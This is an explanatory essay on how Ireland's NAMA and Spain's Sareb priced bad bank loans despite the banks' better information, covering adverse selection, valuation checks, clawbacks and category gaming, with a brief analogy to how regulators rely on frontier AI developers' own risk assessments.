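# How public agencies priced bad loans that banks understood better, and what this teaches regulators of frontier AI

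## Buying what the seller understands better

An asset management company (AMC) is a body, often public, that takes bad loans or property from banks and recovers what it can from them. Newspapers usually call it a bad bank. Governments have set up AMCs after many banking crises. The United States did so in 1989, when its savings and loan associations were collapsing, as did Sweden and several Asian countries in the 1990s, and Ireland and Spain after the 2008 crash. A bank with many loans that borrowers have stopped repaying struggles to raise money, and its managers spend their time chasing debts, so it lends less. If an AMC takes the bad loans, the bank can return to lending while specialists deal with the debtors.

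In *The Case for (and Against) Asset Management Companies in Banking Crises*, a technical note from the International Monetary Fund, Otero-Fernández, Ponce and colleagues (2024) studied state-backed asset management companies (AMCs) created between 1989 and 2022. In most of those with usable figures, the loans that banks handed over exceeded 5% of the country's annual output. The researchers regard the price an AMC pays for the loans as the main determinant of its long-term success. If it pays too much, taxpayers give the bank's shareholders and creditors a hidden subsidy. If it pays too little, the bank's capital shortfall may make the crisis worse. The AMC has to set this price even though the bank understands the loans better than it does.

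### Why the bank knows more

A bank that has lent to a property developer for ten years knows things that outsiders can't learn from a balance sheet, such as whether the developer usually catches up after a missed payment, whether the personal guarantee behind the loan is worth anything, and whether the half-built site has a prospective buyer. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a transaction knows more than the other. It matters most for loans whose repayment depends on how the borrower behaves, so Otero-Fernández and colleagues would leave those with the original bank. Big loans backed by commercial buildings suit an AMC better, because the building has a value whoever the borrower is.

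Some of what the bank knows is in its records, which a buyer could in principle read, but those records are often poor. Troubled banks in particular tend to lack reliable loan databases, clean legal titles and proper records of the collateral (the property a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying). Otero-Fernández and colleagues add that it is not uncommon for banks heading into a crisis to misreport their bad loans and overvalue that collateral. The European Commission's *AMC Blueprint* (2018), a staff guide for governments considering an asset management company (AMC), cites poor and incomparable data as one reason for the gap between what sellers ask and what buyers offer. It advises a new AMC to go through the inherited files with surveyors, engineers and lawyers and fill in what is missing. Bad records hurt the bank too, and its staff may not know whether it ever registered a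 particular mortgage. But they have a fair idea of which files are bad, and the buyer does not.

Due diligence, the buyer's own check of documents, legal title and value, reduces the seller's information advantage but takes time. The Commission's staff estimated that a review of the banks' loans followed by a stress test would take six to twelve months, which is a long time in a banking crisis.

In calmer times a buyer could rely on the market price, but in a crisis there hardly is one. Frightened banks want to sell, few investors have the money or the willingness to buy, and the few sales are a poor guide to what a loan will bring in over ten years. Trading was still thin well after 2008. *Resolution of Nonperforming Loans in the Euro Area* cites estimates, made around the time bad loans peaked there, that banks held some €2,000 billion of unwanted assets, about half of them bad loans, while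 annual sales were slightly more than €100 billion. Investors were interested, but at prices well below what the banks could accept without reducing their capital.

### One loan, four values

Suppose a borrower owes 100 on an office block and has stopped paying. The bank has already written off 25, so it carries the loan in its accounts at a book value of 75. The loan's market value is 30, which is what an investor would pay for it today.

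A patient owner might expect to collect 80, after costs, by waiting six years and selling the building once the market has recovered. If the owner is content with a return of 8% a year, that 80 is worth about 50 now (80 divided by 1.08 six times). This is the loan's long-term economic value, an estimate of what an asset will be worth once the market has recovered. The investor may expect the same 80 but want 18% a year, because money is scarce and the file looks unreliable, so to the investor the 80 is worth only about 30 now.

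If the AMC pays 50, the transfer price is 50. The haircut is the percentage by which the transfer price falls below either the book value or the amount owed. Here it is a third of the book value but half of the amount owed. Two agencies that pay the same price can therefore announce quite different haircuts, so readers need to know which measure an agency used.

The price depends on the forecast that the building will bring in 80, and the people best placed to make that forecast work for the seller. If the building brings in only 60, the loan was worth about 38 and the AMC has overpaid by 12.

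### What happens to an uninformed buyer

Now suppose a bank has many loans, worth anything from 0 to 100, evenly spread, and only the bank knows the value of each. An AMC that cannot tell them apart offers 40 for any of them. The bank sells every loan worth less than 40. Those loans are worth 20 on average, so the AMC loses an average of 20 per loan. If it cuts its offer to 20, it receives loans that average 10. Whatever it offers, the loans it gets are worth at most half that on average, so no price above zero breaks even. This is adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed sellers to offer mainly the assets worth less than the price.

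The model comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which used second-hand cars. Buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car at a suitable price, yet no cars are sold. At a price of 40 on the scale used here, for example, the average car on offer is worth 20 to its owner and 30 to a buyer, so buyers stay away. An AMC that can recover 50% more from each loan than the bank could is in the same position. The usual case for AMCs is that they recover more by pooling debts and hiring specialists, but in this model an AMC would have to recover twice as much as the bank could just to break even.

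In Akerlof's model, the market collapses completely only if quality varies widely. If every loan were worth between 60 and 100 to the bank, the AMC could pay 100 for each, receive loans worth 80 on average, and break even by recovering a quarter more than the bank would. Sorting loans into categories or valuing them one by one, even roughly, helps because it narrows the range over which the bank's private knowledge matters.

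Unlike a car owner, a bank compares an offer with the loan's book value as well as its true value, because a sale below book value exposes a loss and reduces the bank's capital. It may refuse 40 for a loan that it carries at 75 and wait for a recovery, even if its own staff think the loan is worth 30. Banks that have already written their loans down have less reason to refuse, as the European Commission noted in 2018. A voluntary scheme can therefore attract loans worth less than the price and miss the loans on which banks are hiding their losses.

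Compulsory transfers stop banks from selling only their worst loans. If the law makes banks sell every loan at 50, and the loans are worth 50 on average, the AMC breaks even without knowing what any one loan is worth, because it overpays for the worse half by as much as it underpays for the better half. Many governments have made transfers compulsory, mostly for banks that had failed or taken public money, where the state had some leverage. Forcing a healthy private bank to sell is harder. The Commission's staff warned that it encroaches on the bank's fundamental rights and needs a justification in the public interest.

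Banks can still misreport what their loans are worth when they are forced to sell. If the AMC relies on the banks to learn that the average loan is worth 50, and they overstate each loan's value by 10, it pays 60 and loses 10 on each, even though the banks have handed over every loan. Banks can also manipulate the perimeter, the rule that decides which assets, models or companies a scheme covers. If only bad loans have to move, a bank can reclassify a loan to keep it in or out, as Otero-Fernández and colleagues warn. A flat price is also unfair between banks. If one bank's loans average 30 and another's 70, a price of 50 overpays the first by 20 a loan and underpays the second by the same amount. The obvious fix is to price each bank's loans, or each loan, separately, but then the price again depends on the banks' data.

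### Paying above the market on purpose

Governments often intend to pay more than the market would. If the bank with the office block sells at the market value of 30, it loses 45 against book value, and enough losses like that leave it insolvent. If it sells at 50, it loses 25, and the state gets its money back with a return if its estimate of long-term value is right. A large public buyer may also stop prices from falling further. But a government can also hide a rescue by calling an inflated price "long-term value". More than half of the AMCs that Otero-Fernández and colleagues surveyed paid full book value, though many of these had wider duties, such as restructuring banks or insuring deposits.

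The European Union's treaty restricts state aid, roughly any public subsidy that favours particular companies, and governments need the European Commission's approval to grant it. In February 2009, as several governments prepared to relieve their banks of bad assets, the Commission set out how it would judge their plans in *The Treatment of Impaired Assets in the Community Banking Sector*.

The method has two stages. The first establishes the asset's current market value, which the Commission accepted might be close to zero or not exist at all. The second estimates its "real economic value", the Commission's term for long-term value, from the cash the asset should produce over a longer period. A government could pay up to the real economic value, and the part of the price above the market value, 20 in the example, counted as state aid. The bank bore the loss from the book value down to the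 transfer price, which is 25 in the example. The government also had to earn something for its risk, for instance by paying a little less than the real economic value. If it wanted to pay more than that value, it had to impose far-reaching restructuring on the bank and keep some means of getting the extra back later.

Some banks could not carry their full share at once, and the Commission let them contribute later. Where the state insured bad assets instead of buying them, the Commission expected the bank to bear a first loss, typically at least 10% of the portfolio, before the state paid anything. The bank would then bear at least another 10% or so of any further losses. If an insured portfolio of 1,000 loses 300 and both shares are 10%, the bank pays the first 100 and 20 of the remaining 200, and the state pays 180.

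The European Commission also tried to reduce the information gap directly. Before receiving aid, a bank had to fully disclose its impaired assets to the authorities, with a valuation certified by independent experts and validated by the supervisor. Banks had six months to join a scheme, so that they could not delay disclosure in the hope of better terms. Assets acquired after a cut-off date, such as the end of 2008, were ineligible, because otherwise a bank could have kept making careless loans for the state to buy.

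In 2018 the Commission's staff explained real economic value as an estimate that leaves out the extra discounts private investors demand for lack of information and for temporary illiquidity, the difficulty of selling quickly. Leaving out the illiquidity discount makes sense for a buyer who can wait. But the information discount protects an ordinary buyer against the seller in the worked example. A public buyer can safely give it up only if it has closed the information gap in some other way.

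### The remedies

There are seven kinds of remedy, most of which already appear in the 2009 rule. A wide perimeter makes a bank hand over whole categories of loans, so it cannot keep the good ones and send the rest. With independent valuation, an outside expert checks the bank's figures before they are used to set the price. A cautious price leaves a margin for anything the buyer has missed. With a contingent price, the two sides settle part of the payment later, based on what the asset brings in. A first-loss arrangement makes the seller bear losses before the public does. A clawback lets the buyer recover money already paid if the price proves too high or the information wrong. Penalties for false information punish a misstatement whether or not anyone can show that it affected the price.

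Several of these work against the purpose of the sale. In 2009 the Commission recommended clawback clauses for cases where the bank could not bear its losses up front, but in 2018 its staff advised against any clawback after the transfer. They reasoned that if the bank may have to pay money back, the risk has only moved from one side of its balance sheet to the other, and the state is still exposed if the bank fails. This objection also has some force against contingent prices and first loss, because the more a seller remains liable for its own figures, the less relief the sale gives it.

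An AI regulator decides what to allow rather than what to buy, but it too relies largely on figures from the party that gains from a favourable decision. A frontier developer, a company that builds one of the most capable general AI models, writes its own assessment of the serious harm its model could cause and how well its safeguards work. The developer knows which tests it ran, which it dropped and how hard its staff looked for problems. Even if the law makes it disclose the assessment, the regulator is still reading the developer's account. The comparison with bad loans is an analogy, not a finding of the banking literature, and its obvious weak point is that losses on loans can be averaged out. An AMC that pays 50 for every loan can misprice all of them and still break even, because gains on the good loans cover losses on the bad ones, but if one of ten approved AI models causes a disaster,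 the harmlessness of the other nine does not make up for it.

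## Ireland: NAMA valued the loans one by one

Irish banks lent heavily to property developers in the years before 2008. After the crash, much of the land and buildings securing those loans was worth less than the developers owed. In April 2009 the government announced that it would set up an AMC, the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA), to take over the loans. Parliament passed the NAMA Act in November and the agency opened in December. By late 2011 it had paid five banks €31.8 billion for loans on which borrowers owed €74.4 billion. NAMA chose the most laborious way to close the information gap. Its advisers examined each loan, its legal papers and the property securing it, then set a separate price for it.

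### Which loans the banks had to hand over

Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, described the rules in *National Asset Management Agency* (2010). Joining the scheme was voluntary, and two banks whose debts the state had guaranteed stayed out. But a bank that joined could not pick which loans to sell. NAMA could take any loan for buying or developing land, nearly everything else the same borrower owed the bank, and the loans of connected borrowers, whether or not the loans were in arrears. Because NAMA could take nearly all of a borrower's loans, a bank gained little by relabelling one of them. About 23% of the loans by value were still performing at the end of 2010, so NAMA received some good loans along with the bad.

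If a bank objected that a loan fell outside the rules, a senior barrister reviewed the objection. NAMA had referred only five loans to this reviewer by May 2010. It eventually took about 90% of the eligible loans. Most of the remainder belonged to customers of Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland who owed less than €20 million each, and the government decided to leave those loans with the banks.

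### From the bank's template to a price

For each loan, the selling bank filled in a template with about 350 items on the borrower, the loan and the collateral. The bank's lawyers added a due diligence report, in a format NAMA prescribed, disclosing problems such as a default or a flaw in the mortgage. Lawyers hired by NAMA then reviewed the report, sent it back if it was inadequate, and assessed how serious each flaw was. NAMA's head of legal affairs decided how much to take off the price.

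The bank also gave NAMA a warranty that, apart from the flaws disclosed in the report, the loan and security documents were valid, binding and enforceable. NAMA later explained this in a submission published by the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis (2016). A bank that hid a flaw to avoid an immediate cut in the price therefore risked a claim later.

The property valuation came next and mattered most, because property made up almost 95% of the collateral. A valuer working for the bank estimated what each property would have sold for on 30 November 2009, the date NAMA had chosen for the whole portfolio. The valuer also had to accept a duty of care to NAMA in writing, which gave the agency grounds for a claim if careless work cost it money. A professional from NAMA's own panel then reviewed the figure. If the reviewer rejected it, NAMA ordered a new valuation and normally used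 that one.

This check had two weak points. The new valuer saw the rejected valuation and the reasons for rejecting it, so did not start from scratch. NAMA also compared valuations with benchmarks, such as a price per square foot for offices in an area. Its head of portfolio management set the first benchmarks, but after the first batch of loans had transferred, NAMA judged later valuations against those from that batch. If the first valuations were too high, later ones that were also too high would have looked normal.

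NAMA then added an uplift of between 0% and 25% to reach the property's long-term economic value. The consultancy London Economics had calculated that Irish property prices would rise by 18% to 29% over 2010 to 2016 if their past links with factors such as interest rates, population and national income held. It warned that this was not a forecast, and it assumed that current valuations already reflected any glut of property. NAMA was more cautious, with an average uplift of 11% in the first batch, about 6% by the fifth and 8.3% over the whole portfolio.

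One of five outside firms put all this into a model that NAMA's financial advisers had built. The model added up the rents and the eventual sale proceeds and converted them into today's money. The size of the uplift fixed both the waiting time and the interest rate:

| Uplift | Assumed wait before sale | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 3 years | 4.54% |
| Over 10%, up to 15% | 5 years | 5.57% |
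| Over 15% | 8 years | 6.16% |

The discount rates were the yields on Irish government bonds of the same length plus 1.7 percentage points for risk. Because of the steps, a more optimistic valuer could lower the price of property that earned no rent, such as bare land. With a 10% uplift, a site worth 100 today was valued at 110 in three years, or about 96 today. With an 11% uplift, it was valued at 111 in five years, or only about 85 today. For bare land, the "long-term" value always came out below the current one.

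Buildings with tenants fared better. The auditor worked through one loan from the first batch, on which the borrower owed €103.1 million and for which the collateral was a single investment property:

- The property's market value was €62 million, and a 15% uplift made it €71.3 million.
- That sum, due in five years, was worth €54.8 million at the time of the valuation.
- NAMA took off 5.25%, or €2.9 million, for the cost of checking the loans and enforcing the debts.
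- Five years of rent added €20.2 million.

NAMA paid €72.2 million, 30% less than the amount owed. A private buyer of distressed loans, using a discount rate of 11% and no uplift, would have paid €50.4 million. If the waiting time stays at five years, NAMA's lower discount rate accounts for about two thirds of the €21.8 million gap and the uplift for the other third. The finance minister had set the discount rates by regulation and the banks had no say in them, but they could influence the €62 million figure.

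Before NAMA paid, the accounting firm KPMG, as audit coordinator, checked that the valuers had put the right data into the model and had treated similar properties alike. It certified the results for NAMA and for the European Commission, which had to approve the transfer prices as state aid. By April 2014, more than two years after NAMA had finished valuing the loans, the Commission had approved the prices of only the first two batches.

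NAMA had 75 staff in September 2010, so outside firms did most of this work. The banks paid for the checks through the 5.25% deduction.

### How €32.4 billion of property became a price of €31.8 billion

In a 2014 report, which the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis reprinted, the auditor set out the whole calculation for the five banks together:

| Step | € million |
|---|---|
| Market value of the property, November 2009 | 32,417 |
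| Long-term economic value of the property, after the uplift | 35,096 |
| Present value of expected sales and rents | 34,317 |
| Plus cash and other security | +1,856 |
| Less collateral in excess of the debt | −2,874 |
| Less discount for legal flaws | −494 |
| Less cost of checks and enforcement | −1,250 |
| Plus new lending that NAMA paid for in full | +393 |
| Less corrections of errors | −170 |
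| Price | 31,778 |

Borrowers owed €74,414 million, so NAMA's haircut was 57% of the amount owed. Haircuts ranged from 44% at Bank of Ireland to 61% at Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide Building Society, where the lending had been worst.

Despite the uplift, the scheme's best-known feature, the final price was slightly below the property's market value in November 2009. Much of the difference came from the deduction for excess collateral. NAMA never paid more than the borrower owed, so where a building was worth more than the loan, NAMA excluded the surplus from the price.

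The price was still generous for the time. NAMA's advisers estimated that private buyers would have paid only €26.2 billion for the loans, as opposed to the property. The extra €5.6 billion NAMA paid, or 22%, counted as state aid.

### What the checks found

The banks submitted valuations for about 10,700 properties. NAMA accepted 87% of them by number but only 73% by value, because the rejected valuations averaged roughly €7 million and the accepted ones less than €3 million. Of the new valuations, 90% were lower than the bank's figure and 5% were higher. The net cut was €2.3 billion, or about 24% of the banks' original figures for the rejected properties.

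The 24% overvaluation may not hold for all the banks' valuations, because NAMA's reviewers rejected the ones that looked wrong to them, and most of those were, unsurprisingly, too high. The accepted valuations may have been wrong too, but only the rejected ones went to a new valuer. If the accepted valuations had also been 24% too high, NAMA would have overvalued those properties by a further €6 billion. Revaluing a random sample of a few hundred of them, without showing the valuer the bank's figure, would have helped NAMA estimate the error that its reviewers had missed.

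The auditor, Seamus McCarthy, reviewed the process from outside. In December 2013, after newspapers reported claims that NAMA had undervalued loans, he told a parliamentary committee that the worry had been overpayment. According to the transcript, the Oireachtas' *Business of Committee* (2013), his office had sought help from the state's Valuation Office and a former Commissioner of Valuation in Northern Ireland, and the conclusion was that the valuations met industry standards. This supports the method more than the values it produced, because in a market with hardly any sales two competent valuers can follow the same standards and reach very different figures.

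Other figures from the banks were worse. In October 2009 they had indicated that 40% of the loans were producing income, meaning that the borrower was at least paying the interest. When NAMA examined the first batch, it found that 25% were. Frank Daly, NAMA's chairman, said that the banks either had not disclosed the state of their borrowers or had not known it. The difference matters because a penalty for false information normally requires that someone knew it was false. There is evidence that the banks did not know. Some ran several computer systems that could barely exchange data, and until September 2010 they could not give NAMA reliable totals even for basic measures such as the size of the loans relative to the value of the property. When NAMA asked how much unpaid interest the banks had added to the debts, they estimated €6 billion and said their systems could not produce an accurate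 figure. NAMA assumed €9 billion.

The wrong income figure had little effect on the price, because NAMA priced the loans from the property and took rents from the tenancy details in the valuation reports. A buyer that prices from collateral avoids some of the seller's least reliable data. The error did hurt NAMA's plans, contributing to a drop in its forecast lifetime profit from €4.8 billion in October 2009 to €1.0 billion in June 2010.

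For one type of lending, the banks' claims fed directly into the price, and NAMA accepted only about half of them by value. The government had worried that lenders waiting for NAMA would let half-finished projects rot, so it promised that NAMA would apply no haircut to money they lent on normal commercial terms after 7 April 2009. The banks claimed €2.29 billion of such lending, and NAMA accepted €1.17 billion. It accepted 83% of Bank of Ireland's claims and 36% of Anglo's.

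### Paying before the checks were finished

NAMA planned to finish checking each batch of loans before paying for it. It did so for the first two batches, about €27 billion of debt, which it acquired between March and August 2010. The legal work then fell behind because the banks' loan papers were poor and arrived slowly. In October the finance minister made regulations under which NAMA took the remaining loans first and completed the checks afterwards. NAMA acquired about €44 billion of loans, nearly 60% of the total, at an interim price in the last three months of the year.

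When NAMA finished the valuations in March 2012, it paid the banks a net €0.5 billion more, about 1.5% of the total price. The interim price must therefore have been too low on average, which protected NAMA. A bank has more reason to find a missing deed when it is still owed money than when it has been overpaid. If the interim price had been too high, NAMA would also have had to ask for money back from banks that were short of capital.

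### The means of getting money back

Section 93 of the *National Asset Management Agency Act 2009* (Revised Acts, 2009), the clawback provision, required a bank that received more than the Act entitled it to to repay the excess, with interest, within a period that NAMA set. A certificate under NAMA's seal was admissible evidence of the amount, so the agency did not have to prove the sum from scratch.

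NAMA could use the clawback only where it had paid "more than is due". The rules fixed what was due from the value of the property in November 2009, so a later fall in the market gave NAMA no claim. A valuation that was honest and defensible but too high probably gave it none either. In practice NAMA used the clawback mainly where a mortgage turned out to be unenforceable and nobody could repair it. By March 2015 it had recovered €334 million in this way, about 1% of what it had paid, including €214 million from Anglo and €80 million from Allied Irish Banks. NAMA corrected smaller mistakes in the purchase under a separate power, which produced the €170 million in the table above.

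The *National Asset Management Agency Act 2009* (Irish Statute Book, 2009) also has a section on false statements. Parliament passed the Act on 22 November 2009, too late for the figures that turned out most wrong. The banks had answered NAMA's first questionnaires in May and June, and the claim that 40% of loans produced income dates from October. NAMA told the banking inquiry in 2015 that it had reported no loans to the authorities for possible crimes. It had made two complaints to the fraud police about borrowers who might have hidden their assets.

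The other two protections, a contingent price and a first loss borne by the banks, applied whether or not anyone was at fault. NAMA paid 95% of the price in state-guaranteed bonds, which the banks could exchange for cash by lodging them with the European Central Bank. It provided both protections by paying the other 5%, €1.6 billion, in subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debt when there is not enough money to repay everyone. The banks would get interest on this debt only in years when NAMA met its targets, and would get the principal back only if NAMA made a gain over its lifetime.

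If that was not enough, section 225 of the Act allowed the minister to impose a tax surcharge on the participating banks over several years to make up any shortfall left when NAMA closed (NAMA, 2010). But the surcharge was at the minister's discretion, would have come about ten years after the sales, and could reach only banks that still existed. Anglo and Irish Nationwide, which together had received 53% of the money NAMA paid, merged and then went into liquidation in February 2013.

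### Whether 5% could absorb a 10% error

NAMA's business plan gives the figures for a test. It assumed that the agency would pay €40.5 billion for €81 billion of loans, with €2 billion of the price in subordinated debt, and it compared three outcomes in present value:

| What NAMA recovers | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% more than the long-term economic value | €3.9 billion profit |
| The long-term economic value | €1.0 billion profit |
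| 10% less than the long-term economic value | €0.8 billion loss |

In the bad case, the plan assumes that NAMA does not repay the €2 billion of subordinated debt. Even after the banks lose all of that money, the state still loses €0.8 billion.

Recovering 10% more improves the result by €2.9 billion, while recovering 10% less worsens it by only €1.8 billion. The difference of €1.1 billion is roughly what NAMA saves by not repaying the subordinated debt, since €2 billion due in ten years is worth about €1.2 billion now at the plan's discount rate of 5.5%. Without that debt, the loss in the bad case would have been about €1.9 billion. If results change in proportion to recoveries, NAMA could have absorbed a shortfall of about 7%, half thanks to the subordinated debt and half thanks to the profit the plan expected anyway.

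So the answer to the test is no, though 5% was worth having. The valuation checks also mattered. If NAMA had accepted every valuation the banks sent in, it would have valued the property at about €34.7 billion instead of €32.4 billion, and recoveries would have fallen short by nearly 7%, which is about as much as the whole scheme could survive.

### What happened to the loans

Property prices then fell by far more than 7%. Irish commercial property fell by over 20% between November 2009 and March 2012, and Irish house prices fell by almost 17% in 2011 alone. By the end of 2013 NAMA had written down its loans by €4.1 billion, more than two and a half times the subordinated debt. Without the sale, the banks would probably have taken similar losses. The government had moved the risk of further falls to NAMA by basing the price on property values at a date in 2009, and checking the loans more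 carefully could not have prevented that.

Some of the disappointing results came from NAMA's valuation method. In 2011, six borrowers whose accounts the auditor examined brought in about 26% less rent than NAMA had projected when it bought their loans. In the auditor's sample, the main reason was that the valuations had left out the cost of managing the property, which could happen without the banks hiding anything.

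NAMA survived the fall in Irish property prices because it could wait to sell and because a third of the property was in Britain, where commercial prices rose by about 10% while Irish ones fell. It sold London buildings first and held on to most of its Irish property until the market turned. London accounted for 58% of its sales to the end of 2013 and Ireland for 16%. At the end of 2012, write-downs stood at about 4% for borrowers who had owed more than €1 billion and 21% for those who had owed less than €75 million. NAMA had managed the big borrowers itself and left the small ones to the banks, but the big borrowers also held much of the London property, so the gap can't be attributed to closer supervision.

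The Comptroller and Auditor General reviewed NAMA's record again in *National Asset Management Agency* (2026) and estimated that its lifetime return would be about 6.8% a year. The agency had repaid its guaranteed bonds by October 2017 and the subordinated debt in March 2020. The average discount rate in the purchase price was 5%, which is the return NAMA would have made if the money had come in exactly as forecast. The estimated return was therefore moderately better than planned, but well below the 11% or more that NAMA's advisers thought private buyers of such loans would demand.

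When it dissolved in 2026, NAMA put its contribution to the state at €5.6 billion: €4.7 billion in cash, some €0.4 billion in housing and land, and €450 million in tax. It also claimed an overall return of €11.2 billion by adding the €5.6 billion of state aid included in the price it originally paid for the loans. The larger figure is a fair estimate of how much more the loans brought in than private buyers would have paid for them. But it is misleading as a return to taxpayers, because NAMA had paid the aid to the banks. Taxpayers gained from the aid only to the extent that it reduced what the state had to spend on those banks.

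NAMA's profit is weak evidence about whether the 2010 prices were right, because it also reflects the Irish recovery, cheap state-guaranteed funding and NAMA's own building projects. It could hide a 10% overpayment or an underpayment. Because NAMA made a profit, the subordinated debt and the surcharge were never tested by a loss.

### Claiming money from a bank that the state owns

The sales to NAMA forced the banks to recognise losses of €42.6 billion, and the state replaced most of the lost capital. It put €63 billion into Irish financial institutions, which the auditor attributed largely to the haircut on these loans. The state ended up owning Anglo, Irish Nationwide and EBS Building Society, and nearly all of Allied Irish Banks. Private investors kept most of the shares only at Bank of Ireland.

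If NAMA found that it had overpaid a wholly state-owned bank by €100 million and clawed the money back, it would only be moving public money from one public account to another. The bank would have €100 million less, so the state would have to either put in that much more capital or own a bank worth that much less. The same is true of the price itself. If NAMA had paid Anglo an extra €1 billion, NAMA's surplus and the bill for rescuing Anglo would each have shrunk by about that much.

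By this measure most of the protections were weaker than they looked. About 92% of the €334 million that NAMA recovered under section 93 came from the four lenders that the state came to own outright or almost outright. Bank of Ireland repaid €26 million. Each bank also took 5% of its price in subordinated debt, so Bank of Ireland held roughly €280 million of it. That was less than 1% of what NAMA paid for the whole portfolio, and it was the only part of the first loss that would have fallen mainly on private shareholders. A surcharge on the surviving banks would have fallen largely on Allied Irish Banks, and therefore on the state.

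Careful pricing was still useful because the government had to know how much capital each bank needed, and it could not learn this from the banks' own accounts. Valuing the loans one by one gave it a figure that outsiders could believe, even where the state was both buyer and seller. The price also determined how much Bank of Ireland's private shareholders would lose. A clawback from that bank brought in money from outside the state, but the €26 million was less than 0.5% of what NAMA had paid the bank. Anglo, which the state owned, had to return about 1.6%.

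## Spain: Sareb paid a set percentage for each category

Spain set its prices in about three months, whereas NAMA needed more than two years to value its loans. In July 2012 the euro-area countries agreed to lend Spain up to €100 billion to rescue its banks, on condition that it set up an AMC. The authorities announced the prices on 29 October. The AMC, Sareb, took over the first assets on 31 December and the rest in February 2013. According to Sareb's *FAQ*, it bought almost 200,000 loans and properties from nine banks and savings banks for €50.8 billion. Nobody could have valued that many one by one in about three months, so the authorities sorted them into categories, and the Bank of Spain set a price for each category as a percentage of book value.

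All the selling banks had needed state money, and the state's bank rescue fund, the FROB, made them hand over every property developer loan above €250,000 and every repossessed property above €100,000. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Financial Sector Assistance Programme* (2016) defends these thresholds. Smaller properties made up 56% of repossessed properties by number but 14.5% by value, and smaller loans made up 30% of developer loans by number but 2% by value. Leaving them out saved Sareb a lot of work at little risk to the banks.

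### From a stress test to a percentage

In *Spain's bank-level stress tests and "bad bank" solution (Sareb)* (2012), Carbó and Rodríguez describe where the percentages came from. In the summer of 2012 the consultancy Oliver Wyman tested how 14 banking groups, about 90% of the Spanish system, would fare up to 2014. Four audit firms checked a sample of more than 115,000 transactions, and Oliver Wyman extrapolated from a random sample of about 16,000 to the whole. The weak banks lacked €26 billion of capital under the milder of its two economic scenarios and €54 billion under the harsher one. The authorities used the milder scenario as the starting point for Sareb's prices.

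The Bank of Spain then made further deductions. The decree that governed the sale, *Real Decreto 1559/2012, de 15 de noviembre* (BOE, 2012), bases them on the risk that prices would fall further, the cost of managing and financing the assets, and the prospects for selling them. The decree also required an individual valuation of any property, or property securing a loan, where the asset's book value exceeded €20 million, but those valuations served only to work out the percentage for the category, not to set a price for the individual asset.

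The Commission's evaluation gives the resulting haircuts, measured against book value before any write-downs:

| What the bank handed over | Haircut | Price per €100 of book value |
|---|---|---|
| **Repossessed property** | | |
| New housing | 54.2% | €45.80 |
| Developments under construction | 63.2% | €36.80 |
| Land | 79.5% | €20.50 |
| **Loans to property developers, by collateral** | | |
| Finished housing | 32.4% | €67.60 |
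| Unfinished projects | 40.3% | €59.70 |
| Urban land | 53.6% | €46.40 |
| Other land | 56.6% | €43.40 |
| Other collateral | 33.8% | €66.20 |
| No collateral | 67.6% | €32.40 |

The FROB expected average haircuts of 63.1% on property and 45.6% on loans. Figures in Sareb's *Informe Anual 2013* (2014) imply that the actual haircuts were slightly higher, at about 65% and 47%, presumably because the mix of assets differed from the forecast. Sareb paid €11.3 billion for the property and €39.4 billion for the loans, a little under half of their combined €107 billion value on the banks' books.

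These were large haircuts, but the test covered healthy banks such as Santander as well as the failing ones, and only the failing ones sold to Sareb. If the percentages reflected the value of an average Spanish bank's land, they were too generous for the land of the banks that had made the worst loans, and no sample could have corrected this.

### What a percentage of book value rewards

Because the sale was compulsory, overpayments and underpayments within a category could cancel out. But the book values came from the banks. Suppose two banks repossessed identical plots, one after lending €100 on it and the other after lending €60, and each still carried its plot at the amount it had lent. Sareb would pay the first bank €20.50 and the second €12.30, so the more reckless lender would get two thirds more for the same land. NAMA avoided this by valuing the property first and basing the loan's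 price on that.

The boundaries between categories gave sellers a second way to raise the price. A repossessed plot with a book value of €10 million would bring the bank €2.05 million as land. If the bank paid a contractor €200,000 to dig a hole and pour foundations, the plot would count as a development under construction, and the price would rise to €3.68 million. The bank would be €1.43 million better off after paying the contractor, and Sareb would have paid an extra €1.63 million for foundations that the eventual builder might not want.

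Loan prices also jumped between categories. A loan secured on urban land brought €46.40 per €100 of book value, and one secured on an unfinished project brought €59.70. A bank that had already repossessed a plot received €20.50 per €100, while a bank that had left the same plot in the developer's hands could receive €46.40 on the loan. The two book values may have differed, and the developer may still have had other money that a lender could pursue, but the gap is wide enough to leave a bank worse off for repossessing early.

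Bloomberg's *Spain Has a $38 Billion Property Hangover* (2019) reports that some sellers did what the example describes. A person with knowledge of the process told Bloomberg that in some cases holes had been dug and foundations laid on properties to move them into a better category and reduce the discount. The same person thought many of Sareb's assets were grossly overvalued.

This claim comes from one unnamed person speaking seven years after the sale, and the article names no property or bank and gives no number of cases. The article also describes Sareb's own team of about 60 people pricing the assets, although the decree gave that job to the Bank of Spain. Still, the banks did have an incentive to do what this person described, and they had time. The first transfers came two months after the haircuts were announced, and the last came four months after. The stress test auditors did look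 for misclassified assets, and found that banks had put only a few property loans under business lending by mistake. But that is a different error, and the auditors looked before the haircuts were announced.

The story is plausible but unproven. Someone with access to the files could settle it by comparing each plot's category at the transfer with its description in the bank's books at the end of 2011, the date of the accounts used in the stress test. Setting every asset's category as of the end of 2011 would have removed the temptation to reclassify.

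Even if the story is true, the sums are small by Sareb's standards. Sareb would have overpaid €163 million for every €1 billion of land that the banks moved up a category. If they had done this with €3 billion of land, nearly a tenth of all the property they transferred, the overpayment would have been about €0.5 billion, or 1% of the total price.

### Sending assets back

Sareb had some rights against the sellers. Under the decree, Sareb, the FROB or the selling bank could ask the Bank of Spain to settle any dispute about an asset's category. The selling bank also had to cover any costs Sareb later incurred because of errors or omissions, or because of a seller's ordinary legal liability for defects.

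Sareb checked the portfolio in detail during 2013, after it had paid. It reported corrections of €339 million in its annual report for that year, about 0.7% of the price. Sareb had paid in state-guaranteed bonds and made the corrections by cancelling some of them, so it did not have to ask weak banks for cash. About 92% of the corrections came from the banks that the state had already nationalised, where they amounted to 0.85% of the price, compared with 0.2% for the other sellers. The other sellers had sold two months later, so Sareb had less time to find mistakes in their loans, and it expected to make more corrections in 2014.

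According to the report, the legal ground for cancelling the bonds was that the banks' lists had included assets outside the categories that had to be transferred. That ground would not have applied to the foundations trick, because a bank that lays real foundations on a plot can truthfully describe it as under construction, and the plot still belongs in one of those categories.

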